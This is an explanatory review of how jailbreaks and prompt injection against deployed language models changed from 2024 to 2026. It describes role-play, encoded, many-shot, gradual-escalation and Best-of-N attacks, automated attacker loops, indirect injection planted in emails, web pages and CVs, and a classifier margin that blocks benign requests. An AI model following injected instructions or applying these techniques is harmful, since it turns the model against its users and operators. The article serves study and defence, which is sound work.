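# How attacks on deployed language models changed from 2024 to 2026, and why older defences stopped working

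## The attacks, the defences and the claim to be tested

A deployed language model is a text-generating AI system available to people outside the company that built it, through a chatbot, a programming interface or another firm's product. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or malicious software, and businesses that build on the models add their own rules. Attacks are attempts to get round these restrictions or to turn a model against the person using it. They can do more harm than in 2024 because many models can now take actions as well as write text. An *agent*, a language model connected to tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line, can send emails or delete files.

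The common claim that older safeguards stop working as attackers become more sophisticated combines at least three separate claims. "Sophisticated" can also mean several things that do not increase together.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. Suppose a cooking assistant has a rule against discussing desserts. A user who asks it for a short story about a pastry chef and gets a trifle recipe in the story has jailbroken it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on jailbreaks, defines this formally. The attacker starts with a request $P_{harm}$ that the model would refuse and applies a transformation $T$ to get a disguised prompt, $P_j = T(P_{harm})$. The model answers with a response $R$. A judge then compares $R$ with the original request, not the disguised prompt, and returns true or false.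 A story about a pastry chef with no usable recipe therefore counts as a failed jailbreak.

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator (the business that runs the product). In the direct form, the attacker is the user. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a user whose text overrides more trusted instructions, typically the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. For example, a user might try to make a railway's booking assistant write limericks by telling it to ignore its instructions about trains.

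In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in material that the model reads during a task, such as a web page, an email or a file. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example in which a user asks an agent to put 20 apples in a shopping cart and an attacker's interference leads it to add 10 bananas. NIST explains that such attacks are possible because a model receives instructions and data through the same channel. An indirect injection often harms the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the harm usually falls on outsiders.

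The two categories overlap, and researchers draw the line in different places. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish how an attack enters from what it aims to do, and they count an injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy. The banana episode is not a jailbreak under that definition, because it broke no such policy, but Mao and colleagues present it as the jailbreaking of an agent. A figure for "jailbreaks of agents" is therefore hard to interpret unless the term is defined alongside it.

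### Testing a defence

A *static evaluation* runs a defence against a fixed list of attacks collected beforehand. For example, a tester tries a hundred known tricks on the cooking assistant and counts how many work. An *adaptive attack* changes in response to the defence it meets. A tester who notices that the assistant's filter looks for the word "dessert" asks about the course after the main one instead. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) hold that only adaptive testing gives convincing evidence of robustness, because a defence must withstand the strongest attacker it will face, not the average past one. They also assume that this attacker knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power, as is normal in computer security. Any fixed list is also a small sample of the possible attacks. Mia and colleagues, in a literature search last updated in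 August 2026, found 116 distinct jailbreak attacks and 63 distinct defences.

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. If 20 of 100 tries at the cooking assistant yield a recipe, the rate per attempt is 20%. The rate per task can be much higher, because an attacker can try the same task many times. If each try succeeds 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 15 tries is $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or about 54%. The success rate is then 5% per attempt and about 54% per task.

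Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI models for security weaknesses, publishes a tracker whose benchmarks include indirect prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed (real ones are neither), 94.3% within 15 attempts would correspond to only about 17% per attempt. Comparing that 17% with another tester's rate for 15 attempts would be meaningless.

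Mia and colleagues also object that the rate with a defence switched on does not show how much the defence contributed, because modern models resist many attacks without any extra defence. If a bare model lets 5% of attacks through and a filter brings that to 4%, the filter has lowered the rate by one percentage point. They found too that an agent can have a low rate for its final answers and still behave unsafely earlier on, in its planning, memory or use of tools.

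*Black-box access* means that an attacker can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's internals. Anyone who types into the cooking assistant's chat window has it. Nasr and colleagues also describe white-box access, in which the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute exactly how a change to the input would shift the output, and a middle case, in which the attacker sees only the outputs and the probabilities behind them. NIST also classifies attackers by whether they control the queries, the documents the model will read, or the model itself. Black-box access restricts attackers less than it seems to, because they can develop an attack on a model whose parameters are public and then try it on a closed one. NIST notes that such attacks sometimes transfer.

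### One request, from start to finish

Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to read the week's messages from suppliers and reorder printer paper.

The account that sends the request affects how it is handled. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, reports that accounts assessed as higher risk face stricter limits on cybersecurity help. An *input classifier*, a separate model that flags or blocks suspicious text, can then screen the worker's sentence. The operator's software joins that sentence to the system prompt, which might tell the assistant to discuss only office supplies and to treat the contents of emails as information, never as orders. Some operators also wrap outside text in tags to separate it from the trusted instructions.

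When the combined text reaches the model, the defence is *safety training*, in which the developer teaches the model to refuse some requests. Developers can also attach a detector that monitors the model's internal activity while it generates an answer. According to Business Standard, OpenAI is developing such detectors that can interrupt a response and block a tool call.

The assistant then opens the mailbox. An indirect injection would enter here, in a supplier's email, after the input classifier has passed the worker's harmless request. Unless the operator also screens the emails, nothing outside the model has checked them.

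The assistant next proposes an order. *Limits on tools* determine whether it can go through. The operator might allow purchases only from approved suppliers, cap the sum, or require a person to confirm. These limits need not depend on the model behaving well. NIST recommends designing systems on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it, in which case a spending cap protects the operator better than another line in the system prompt. An *output classifier* screens what the model has written before the worker receives it. Finally, *account-level monitoring* covers the longest period, looking for attack patterns across many requests from one user or group, so it can catch a person who splits a forbidden project into innocent-looking questions. The operator can respond with a ban.

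Three layers of defence that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only one in a thousand if they failed independently, but up to one in ten if their failures coincided. NIST warns that detection systems can fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. Layers can also block legitimate work. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests that the cybersecurity classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model block out of caution, although many are benign. Widening the margin stops more attacks but also more legitimate work.

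### What "sophisticated" could mean

The simplest difference to measure between attacks is the number of turns they take. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) covers only single-turn attacks, which use one message. Crescendo, a multi-turn technique that Microsoft researchers described in 2024, starts with innocent questions and moves gradually towards the forbidden material. Microsoft reported that it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

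Attacks also differ in how automated they are. Crescendo was first carried out by hand, and its developers later had a second language model write the messages. NIST describes a general scheme in which one model proposes attacks, the target answers, and a third model judges whether the attack worked, with no person involved.

More automation does not always make an attack stronger, though. GCG, a method from 2023, uses white-box access to search for a short string of text that makes a model comply. Nasr and colleagues report that finding a string of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. They also report that expert humans, working by trial and error, routinely outperform such automated attacks. The access and knowledge an attack requires therefore indicate how many people could carry it out, but they are a poor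 guide to how well it works.

Expert hours and money are more useful measures for a defender. The security nonprofit FAR.AI measured the cost of finding a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works across many forbidden requests on the same system. To count in its test, a method had to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding one cost roughly $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost above $14,200. These prices apply to a search that combined publicly documented techniques. The test does not show whether a determined specialist with a new idea would pay more or less.

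Finally, attacks differ in what a success lets the attacker do. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks scores each one on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to turn into a running attack, and how easy it is to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, has published a scale with four similar factors. The Forum grades each factor from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

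Both scales use a moving baseline. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, but the same behaviour scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Average severity could therefore fall for years even if no defence improved.

The dispute over Fable 5 shows that an attack requiring little effort can have large consequences. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that Amazon got the model to look for security flaws by rewording a security exercise as a request to repair code. The US government responded with export restrictions, and the model was unavailable for three weeks. Yet the attack took few turns and little automation, access or money. Anthropic considered the jailbreak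 minor. Techzine agreed because weaker models could find the same flaws, though it admitted that it knew few of the specifics. Anthropic had an interest in that verdict, but the comparison with weaker models is the right kind of evidence for it.

### Three claims in one

The statement that yesterday's safeguards stop working can mean any of the following:

- A fixed defence fails against newer attacks.
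- Old attacks also fail against newer defences.
- Attackers as a whole are gaining on defenders.

Researchers test whether a fixed defence fails by keeping it unchanged while they improve the attack. Nasr and colleagues did this with 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. This result counts against those 12 defences as they stood, but it doesn't show what happens once developers respond.

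Developers test whether old attacks fail by running them against new defences. OpenAI's regression tests repeat jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that the current safeguards still cover them. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain is large if the company's own measurement is right, but a score on an existing set of tests does not show how Astra would fare against an attack designed for it. Developers also can repair only the weaknesses they learn about, and they have to choose to do so. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complains that AI companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act.

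Both claims can be true without settling whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Suppose breaking a company's 2024 system cost $1,000 when it was new and costs $10 now, while breaking its 2026 system costs $100,000. The old defence has weakened, and the new one is far stronger. An attacker who must use the new system is much worse off than in 2024, but one who can get equally useful help from a competitor's model for $60 is better off. The overall balance therefore depends on the lowest price among all the models that can do the job. FAR.AI makes the same point when it warns that an attacker whom one model refuses can move to the next.

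To show that attackers as a whole are gaining, evidence would therefore have to track that lowest price over time, what the purchase is worth to attackers, and what they do with it outside the laboratory. Statements about trends in technique are not enough. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, has warned that attackers are becoming more sophisticated and now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. He may well be right, but the best-defended models could still be harder to break than they were a year earlier.

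### History: the position at the start of 2024

By January 2024 the main types of attack were already public. Users shared hand-written role-play prompts, the best known being DAN ("Do Anything Now"). In 2023 researchers had published GCG, early work on indirect prompt injection, and PAIR and TAP, two methods that use one language model to refine attacks on another. Some of the first defences were little more than extra sentences in the system prompt. Nasr and colleagues recall that developers added a short line to switch a feature off, and attackers soon learned to add a line that switched it on again. An earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy came out that month. A security researcher quoted in SecurityWeek praised it for covering both DAN and indirect injection, and for being clear that the problem remained unsolved.

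## Jailbreaks: from hand-written prompts to automated search

The hand-written prompts that users shared in 2023 looked very different from one another, but *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced the success of most of them to two gaps in safety training. Researchers still use this explanation.

Developers first train a model to predict text from a huge and varied collection, then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims can conflict, a weakness Wei and colleagues call *competing objectives*. An attacker exploits it with a prompt that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless instruction or producing very unlikely text. When Wei and colleagues told GPT-4 to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase, it gave forbidden answers to 22% of 32 harmful requests. When they changed the phrase to a simple greeting, the figure fell to 6%,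 presumably because a refusal can easily follow a greeting.

The other gap, *mismatched generalization*, exists because safety training covers much less material than the model's original training. A model may have learned Morse code from the web without being trained on any refusals in Morse code. It can then understand a harmful request in Morse code without its refusal training taking effect.

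Wei and colleagues could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, so their evidence is indirect. Attacks they designed to exploit the two gaps worked, and control versions that left out the supposed cause mostly failed.

### Four families of jailbreak

In a *role-play* jailbreak, the user assigns the model a character and gives detailed instructions for staying in it. The cooking assistant, for example, might be told to play a pastry chef who has never heard of the rule against desserts. This family relies mainly on competing objectives, because the instructions to play the part conflict with the training to refuse. Wei and colleagues tested a popular prompt of this type, known as AIM. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave forbidden answers to 97% of the requests, GPT-4 to 75% and Claude v1.3 to none. Claude refused even a harmless question in the same frame, so Anthropic had apparently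 trained it against role-play in particular. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks in the comparison still succeeded on Claude.

Attackers now combine role-play with other techniques. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026), AI models attacked nine models released in 2024 and 2025. The attacking models placed their requests in a hypothetical situation about 66% of the time, but this figure doesn't show how often the technique would have worked alone.

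*Disguised or encoded requests* exploit mismatched generalization. They are written in a form that the model can read but that safety training probably did not cover, such as a cipher, a little-used language or Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. In Wei and colleagues' tests, attacks with both the request and the answer in Base64 succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude v1.3. GPT-4 was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo because it was more capable. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read Base64, so its answers were almost always confused. Combining simple techniques, including Base64, raised the success rate to 94% on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude.

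Later jailbreak prompts disguise a request by drawing a sensitive word as a picture made of typed characters, or by presenting the request as a programming task. Mia and colleagues list poor transfer to strongly aligned models among the common limits of attacks through the user's prompt, which suggests that a single disguise is now less reliable. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), however, starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model blocks individually can still succeed together, because its safety training did not cover the combination.

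*Many-shot jailbreaking*, which Cem Anil and colleagues described in 2024, exploits the long inputs that models now accept. The user fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers forbidden questions, then asks the real question at the end. The method uses more than 100 examples, according to *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024). Competing objectives are the natural explanation, since a model trained to predict text tends to continue a pattern. Mismatched generalization may also contribute if safety training contained few prompts of that length. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), the success rate followed a power law in the number of invented examples, rising steadily but with diminishing returns.

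Many-shot prompts also strengthen other attacks. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) reports that adding them to repeated attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate per request from 6,000 to 274. The result is weak evidence about current models because the model tested dates from 2024. A prompt containing a hundred forbidden exchanges also gives an input classifier a lot of forbidden text to detect.

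*Gradual escalation* avoids that weakness. In Russinovich and colleagues' Crescendo attack, each innocent-looking message refers to something the model has just written. A user might ask the cooking assistant about the history of Sunday lunch, then about what people ate at the end of it, and then for more detail on one of the dishes in the answer. They explain that models tend to follow patterns and give weight to recent text, especially their own. This is another case of competing objectives. Russinovich and colleagues add that developers had aimed safety training mostly at single messages, which also points to mismatched generalization.

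"Great, Now Write an Article About That" first tested Crescendo, a multi-turn jailbreak, by hand on ten forbidden tasks and seven models, with at most four attempts per task. It succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations, though an output filter was triggered in two of them. When a model refused, the testers usually edited the question and sent it again, which removed the refusal from the conversation. An automated version then beat earlier methods by 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro.

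Later results are more mixed. Panfilov and colleagues gave Crescendo and two single-message methods, PAIR and TAP, the same number of queries. Crescendo did worse overall but better on the more robust targets. The researchers suspect that its original results owed much to GPT-4, which had written the attack messages. The attackers in Hagendorff and colleagues' study also escalated gradually, and their success varied widely by target. DeepSeek-V3 fully answered 90% of the requests for at least one attacker, while Claude 4 Sonnet fully answered 2.86%.

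### Automated search as a loop

People who write jailbreaks by hand try something, read the answer and adjust. Automated methods do the same with a program. Mao and colleagues express the goal as an optimisation problem:

$$x^* = \underset{x}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; P(M(x) = y_{attack})$$

$M$ is the target model, $x$ is an input, and $y_{attack}$ is the output the attacker wants. The best input, $x^*$, is the one most likely to make $M$ produce that output. Nobody can test every possible input, so the program works towards $x^*$ in rounds.

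Suppose an attacker wants a trifle recipe from the cooking assistant. The program *proposes* ten differently worded requests and sends them. A judge, usually another language model, *scores* each answer, giving zero for a refusal, three for vague remarks about custard, and ten for a usable recipe. The program then *selects* the two best requests and *updates* the proposer so that the next ten resemble them. The program repeats this until an answer scores ten or the budget runs out. The main methods differ in how they update the proposer, which determines how much access to the target they need.

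*Gradient methods*, such as GCG, need white-box access because they use the model's gradients to calculate which small changes to a text would most increase the probability of the desired output. To attack a closed model, GCG must find strings on another model that also work on the target. These strings tend to be gibberish, and Hagendorff and colleagues point out that a *perplexity filter*, which flags improbable text, can easily catch them.

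*Evolutionary search* makes random changes to a set of prompts, keeps those that score best and changes them again. It needs only the target's outputs and a score for each. PAPILLON, one of the methods in Mia and colleagues' review, mutates short jailbreak prompts in this way. Because the changes are random, the search may use many queries on prompts that don't work.

In *reinforcement learning*, the proposer is itself a language model, and training rewards each success by adjusting the model's parameters to make similar attempts more likely. Training takes the most resources, and afterwards the attacker can move to a new request with few queries. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes attacker models with only a billion parameters that jailbroke much larger models. OpenAI trains an attacker of this general type against its own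 products.

An ordinary language model can act as the attacker without any training. It reads the target's refusal and writes another version of the prompt. PAIR refines one prompt repeatedly, while TAP explores several branches and drops the weak ones. The attacker adapts through its context, which grows with each attempt. Panfilov and colleagues describe how the attacker model receives all its earlier prompts, the target's replies and the judge's comments before it writes the next message. Written feedback carries more information than a single number, which explains why such attackers need so few queries.

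| Method | Access needed | Feedback | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Parameters of the target or of a similar open model | How small changes to the text shift the output probabilities | 256,000 for one GCG string, by Nasr and colleagues' count |
| Evolutionary search | Outputs | A score for each candidate | Candidates × rounds, for example 20 × 50 = 1,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | Outputs | A reward for an attempt or a single turn | Many in training, few afterwards |
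| Language model as attacker | Outputs | Replies and a judge's comments, in words | Up to 25 per request in Panfilov and colleagues' tests |

A program can also search among existing jailbreaks instead of writing new ones. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) treats this choice as a *bandit problem*, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines while paying for every pull. The program tries prompts, records which ones work on the target and shifts its attempts towards them. Even after the researchers removed the 60 best jailbreaks and left only the ten weakest, it reached a success rate of about 50% across 15 target models, compared with about 20% for choosing at random among those ten. An old jailbreak that looks nearly useless on average may therefore still work well on particular models, and a simple program can find out which ones.

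### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Automation makes repetition cheap. For $k$ independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $k = 100$, this comes to $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. A model that refuses 99 times out of 100 would therefore probably comply at least once if someone asked 100 times.

Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some requests are much harder than others. Assuming independence can make an estimate too high or too low. Suppose half the requests in a test succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each request break only about 43% of them, and no number of attempts can break more than half.

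Repeated attempts may also be effectively identical. Models usually choose each word partly at random, but an operator can switch the randomness off, and then the same prompt gets practically the same answer every time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a success rate over $N$ attempts is meaningful only if the attempts differ, which requires randomness in the prompt, the target or the defence. It recommends counting the distinct responses for each request and dividing by $N$. In its main tests the result was between 0.97 and 1.00, so nearly every attempt produced a different response.

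Attackers can succeed more often than the formula predicts if they learn from their failures, which raises $p$ over successive attempts. Providers can make success less likely by blocking an account after a series of suspicious requests.

Hughes and colleagues tested repetition with a method called Best-of-N. It randomly changes the spelling and capitals of a request, keeps it readable, and sends new versions until one works or it reaches the limit of $N$ attempts. It does not use the results of earlier attempts to choose later ones. They ran it on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful test requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form, 41% within 100 altered attempts, and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o complied with 50% within 100 attempts and 89% within 10,000, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from zero on the plain requests to 50%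 after 10,000 attempts. Versions for images and speech also worked, although the image version was less effective than the text one.

The simple formula is far off for Claude. If all requests were equally hard, a 41% success rate within 100 attempts would imply about 0.5% per attempt, and practically 100% within 10,000 attempts. But for 22% of the requests, all 10,000 attempts failed, so those requests must have been far harder than average.

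Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fitted the results better:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

ASR is the attack success rate per request, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model. The two figures for Claude imply a $b$ of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the left-hand side by a little under half. Extending the curve would give an ASR of about 88% at 100,000 attempts, a number the study did not test. For text, forecasts of the ASR at 10,000 attempts based on 1,000 attempts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average.

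*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the results follow a clean power law. It also points to an established mathematical result that averaging over many tasks with different success rates can by itself produce curves of this type. Attacks succeed on the easy requests early, and progress slows because the hard ones remain. The curve's shape may therefore reflect the mix of requests in HarmBench as much as any property of the model. The forecasts can still be useful for that mix, but they are a poor guide to any single dangerous request.

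With 500 attempts, randomly altered text prompts succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as plain repetition on three leading models. Yet no single alteration seems to have been special, since a successful prompt worked only about 20% of the time when Hughes and colleagues sent it again. Best-of-N succeeds by trying many slightly different inputs, some of which the model happens to refuse less reliably. It also got past circuit breakers, a published defence that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers. The attack succeeded on 52% of requests to the defended Llama model, compared with 94% for an undefended one.

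### Reasoning models as attackers

Best-of-N takes many attempts but no skill. Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether an AI model could carry out attacks that do require skill. They used four *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in hidden notes before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each received one set of instructions to persuade another model to answer a forbidden request, along with a list of possible techniques. It then held a ten-turn conversation with the target model without further help. The test covered nine target models and 70 requests in seven categories, including cybercrime, poisons and weapons.

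The headline success rate was 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests received a fully harmful answer in at least one of the 36 combinations of attacker and target. If all 36 conversations had been independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 9% per conversation would have produced this result. Neither condition held, as the differences between models show. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 got a fully harmful answer from at least one target on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 on 13%. Among the targets, GPT-4o gave at least one attacker a fully harmful answer on 61% of the requests, o4-mini on 34% and Llama 3.1 70B on 33%.

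The conversations made a large difference. When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly to the target models, the worst performer, DeepSeek-V3, gave a fully harmful answer to 4.28% of them. They also tested DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, as the attacker on ten requests, and only four of the 900 answers it obtained reached the top score. They conclude that reasoning ability is essential to the attack.

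That conclusion seems too strong. The control used one non-reasoning model and a small subset of requests. That model's average harm score, 0.885 on a scale from 0 to 5, was also higher than the 0.55 average for Qwen3, a reasoning model, in the main experiment. Qwen3 did badly because it often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes confused its role and began to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1, the most successful attacker, sometimes stopped after getting a harmful answer because its own safety training took over. The study gives good evidence that some off-the-shelf models can run effective attacks, but weaker evidence about which ability makes them effective.

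Hagendorff and colleagues also tested a defence. They added a fixed reminder to every message that reached the target, telling it to refuse firmly if the conversation had been escalating towards harm. DeepSeek-R1 then succeeded with only five of 900 messages. However, they did not measure how many legitimate conversations the reminder would disrupt. They also did not redesign the attack instructions to overcome it, and Nasr and colleagues' work on 12 published defences is a good reason not to trust the low success rate until someone has tried to do so.

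### The gap in capability between attacker and target

As models improve, they may become both better attackers and harder targets. Panfilov and colleagues tried to measure both effects. They used about 1,500 harmful examples to remove the safety training from 22 open models, so that none would refuse to attack. They then ran more than 600 pairings of attacker and target with four methods: PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and PAP, which uses persuasion techniques. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attack had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests.

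An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Success against a given target fell sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's. To combine the two results, Panfilov and colleagues defined the *capability gap* as

$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

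where $a$ and $t$ are the exam scores of the attacker and the target. The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. The median curve across targets was

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{ASR}) = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79.$$

For a target that scores 80% on the exam, the curve predicts that the best attacker in the study, which scored about 62%, would succeed on roughly 9% of the requests. An attacker that also scored 80% would succeed on about 31%, and one that scored 90% on about 65%. A deployed model that isn't updated therefore becomes easier to break as better attackers appear, even if nobody invents a new technique. So Panfilov and colleagues recommend that companies retest their existing products whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

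The curve also implies that a fixed attacker will succeed less often against newer models. Panfilov and colleagues treat a human red-teamer as an attacker who scores 89.8% on a multiple-choice exam, and forecast that human success will decline steadily once models exceed that score. This forecast is much less reliable than the measurements. The exam is an odd measure of a person's skill at jailbreaking, and Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that humans apply what they discover on one problem to the next, which their attackers could not do.

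A more serious difficulty is that more capable models have often received more safety work too, so robustness attributed to a higher exam score could come from that work instead. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. In Hagendorff and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 70B was also much harder to break than DeepSeek-V3, although DeepSeek-V3 is the more capable model.

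The best counter-evidence comes from *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies's talk about the work of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly more robust. The large gains came from targeted work by companies, such as extra training and separate classifiers. Between two models released six months apart, the time his team needed to jailbreak them rose about 40-fold. On a single model, his team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. General capability cannot explain that difference, because the model was the same.

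Both findings can be right. Panfilov and colleagues tested a broad set of requests, most of them probably outside the narrow areas that companies defend hardest, and general capability may matter more where there is little special protection. Their claim about attackers is better supported than their claim about targets, because they removed the attackers' safety training, one of the main confounders. The claim could still fail for attackers with special training. A small model trained to jailbreak through reinforcement learning may attack far better than its exam score suggests, although Panfilov and colleagues note that such attackers often transfer poorly to newer targets.

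### Where automation still falls short

An automated attack can use a good idea thousands of times, but a person often still has to supply the idea. Hagendorff and colleagues found that their automated attackers mostly stuck to the techniques in their instructions and showed little creativity. Panfilov and colleagues write that people discovered how to spread attacks over several turns and split requests into pieces. These techniques transfer well between models, but automated systems do not usually find them unaided.

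Cost is a small obstacle to jailbreaking weakly defended models on easy requests. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 to run Best-of-N with 100 attempts on GPT-4o, which succeeded on 50% of requests. At the same price per attempt, 10,000 attempts would cost at most $900 and succeed on 89%. The requests that need the most attempts are by far the most expensive. A universal jailbreak of the best-defended systems costs even more, based on FAR.AI's prices.

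Scoring is a harder problem, because the search depends on an accurate judge. If the judge mistakes a useless answer for a harmful one, the search stops too early. Hughes and colleagues therefore reviewed every apparent success by hand. Removing the false successes made progress on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 appear to level off, because the program had already stopped searching on those requests. Judges can also miss real successes. Russinovich and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes acknowledged that a task was complete but refused to label it a success because doing so would break its safety rules. They added a second judge to check the first.

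Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) report in their preprint that three judge models agreed moderately, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.469 to 0.549, where zero is chance agreement and one is perfect. The judges agreed more closely on a measure that gives credit for near misses. The team checked some of the harmful answers for accuracy but could not check them all.

The quality of the judge matters more to a real attacker than to a researcher. Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker fixed and changed the judge, and found that this hardly affected whether at least one of 25 attempts succeeded. A better judge only made the attempt it ranked first more likely to be a good one. Researchers can check all 25 answers afterwards with a reliable grader. Someone who wants dangerous instructions because they lack the expertise may be unable to tell the one correct answer from the plausible mistakes,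 and acting on a mistake could have serious consequences.

Finally, automated search leaves traces that a provider can detect. Account-level monitoring can easily spot ten thousand misspelled versions of one request from a single account, even if every message gets past the input classifier. Best-of-N reaches its success rates only if the provider lets the attempts continue. Language models acting as attackers have an advantage beyond needing fewer queries, because ten turns of ordinary conversation attract much less attention. If an attacker runs the search on an open model, the closed model's provider sees almost no trace of it, because it receives only the finished prompt.

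## Prompt injection: from hidden text to attacks on agents

Someone who jailbreaks a model needs access to it, and the provider can close their account. Indirect prompt injection works without the attacker having access, because an innocent user passes the attack to the model. The provider sees only a normal request from a normal customer, so account-level monitoring reveals little about the attack.

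### One sequence of tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_t),$$

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. The system prompt, the user's request and any retrieved email or web page all sit in the same sequence $x_1, \ldots, x_t$. Developers can put markers between the parts and train the model to give the system prompt more weight. But the markers are tokens too, and training only changes the probabilities. No separate mechanism prevents a sentence in an email from affecting the next token in the way that a sentence in the system prompt would.

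Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem in databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a web form, and a badly written website passes it on as part of its own command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the contents of the form separately, so the database never treats the contents as a command.

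Language models don't separate instructions from data, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. He gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application. The recruiter can't send the CV as pure data, because the model processes it in the same way as the instructions. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that their operators can only reduce the risk and limit the damage.

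The comparison with running a stranger's code goes back to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". Greshake and colleagues also noticed that some products screened what users typed but did not apply the same screening to what the model retrieved.

### From open commands to ordinary-looking text

The earliest injections openly told a model to disregard its instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that early attackers could edit a Wikipedia article to include direct orders to visiting AI agents, and that models often followed them.

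Attackers could hide such orders from people. Greshake and colleagues describe invisible text, instructions inside images, encoded instructions, and a short injection that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. However, a filter that reads the same characters as the model can still read invisible text, and an explicit command gives it something obvious to detect.

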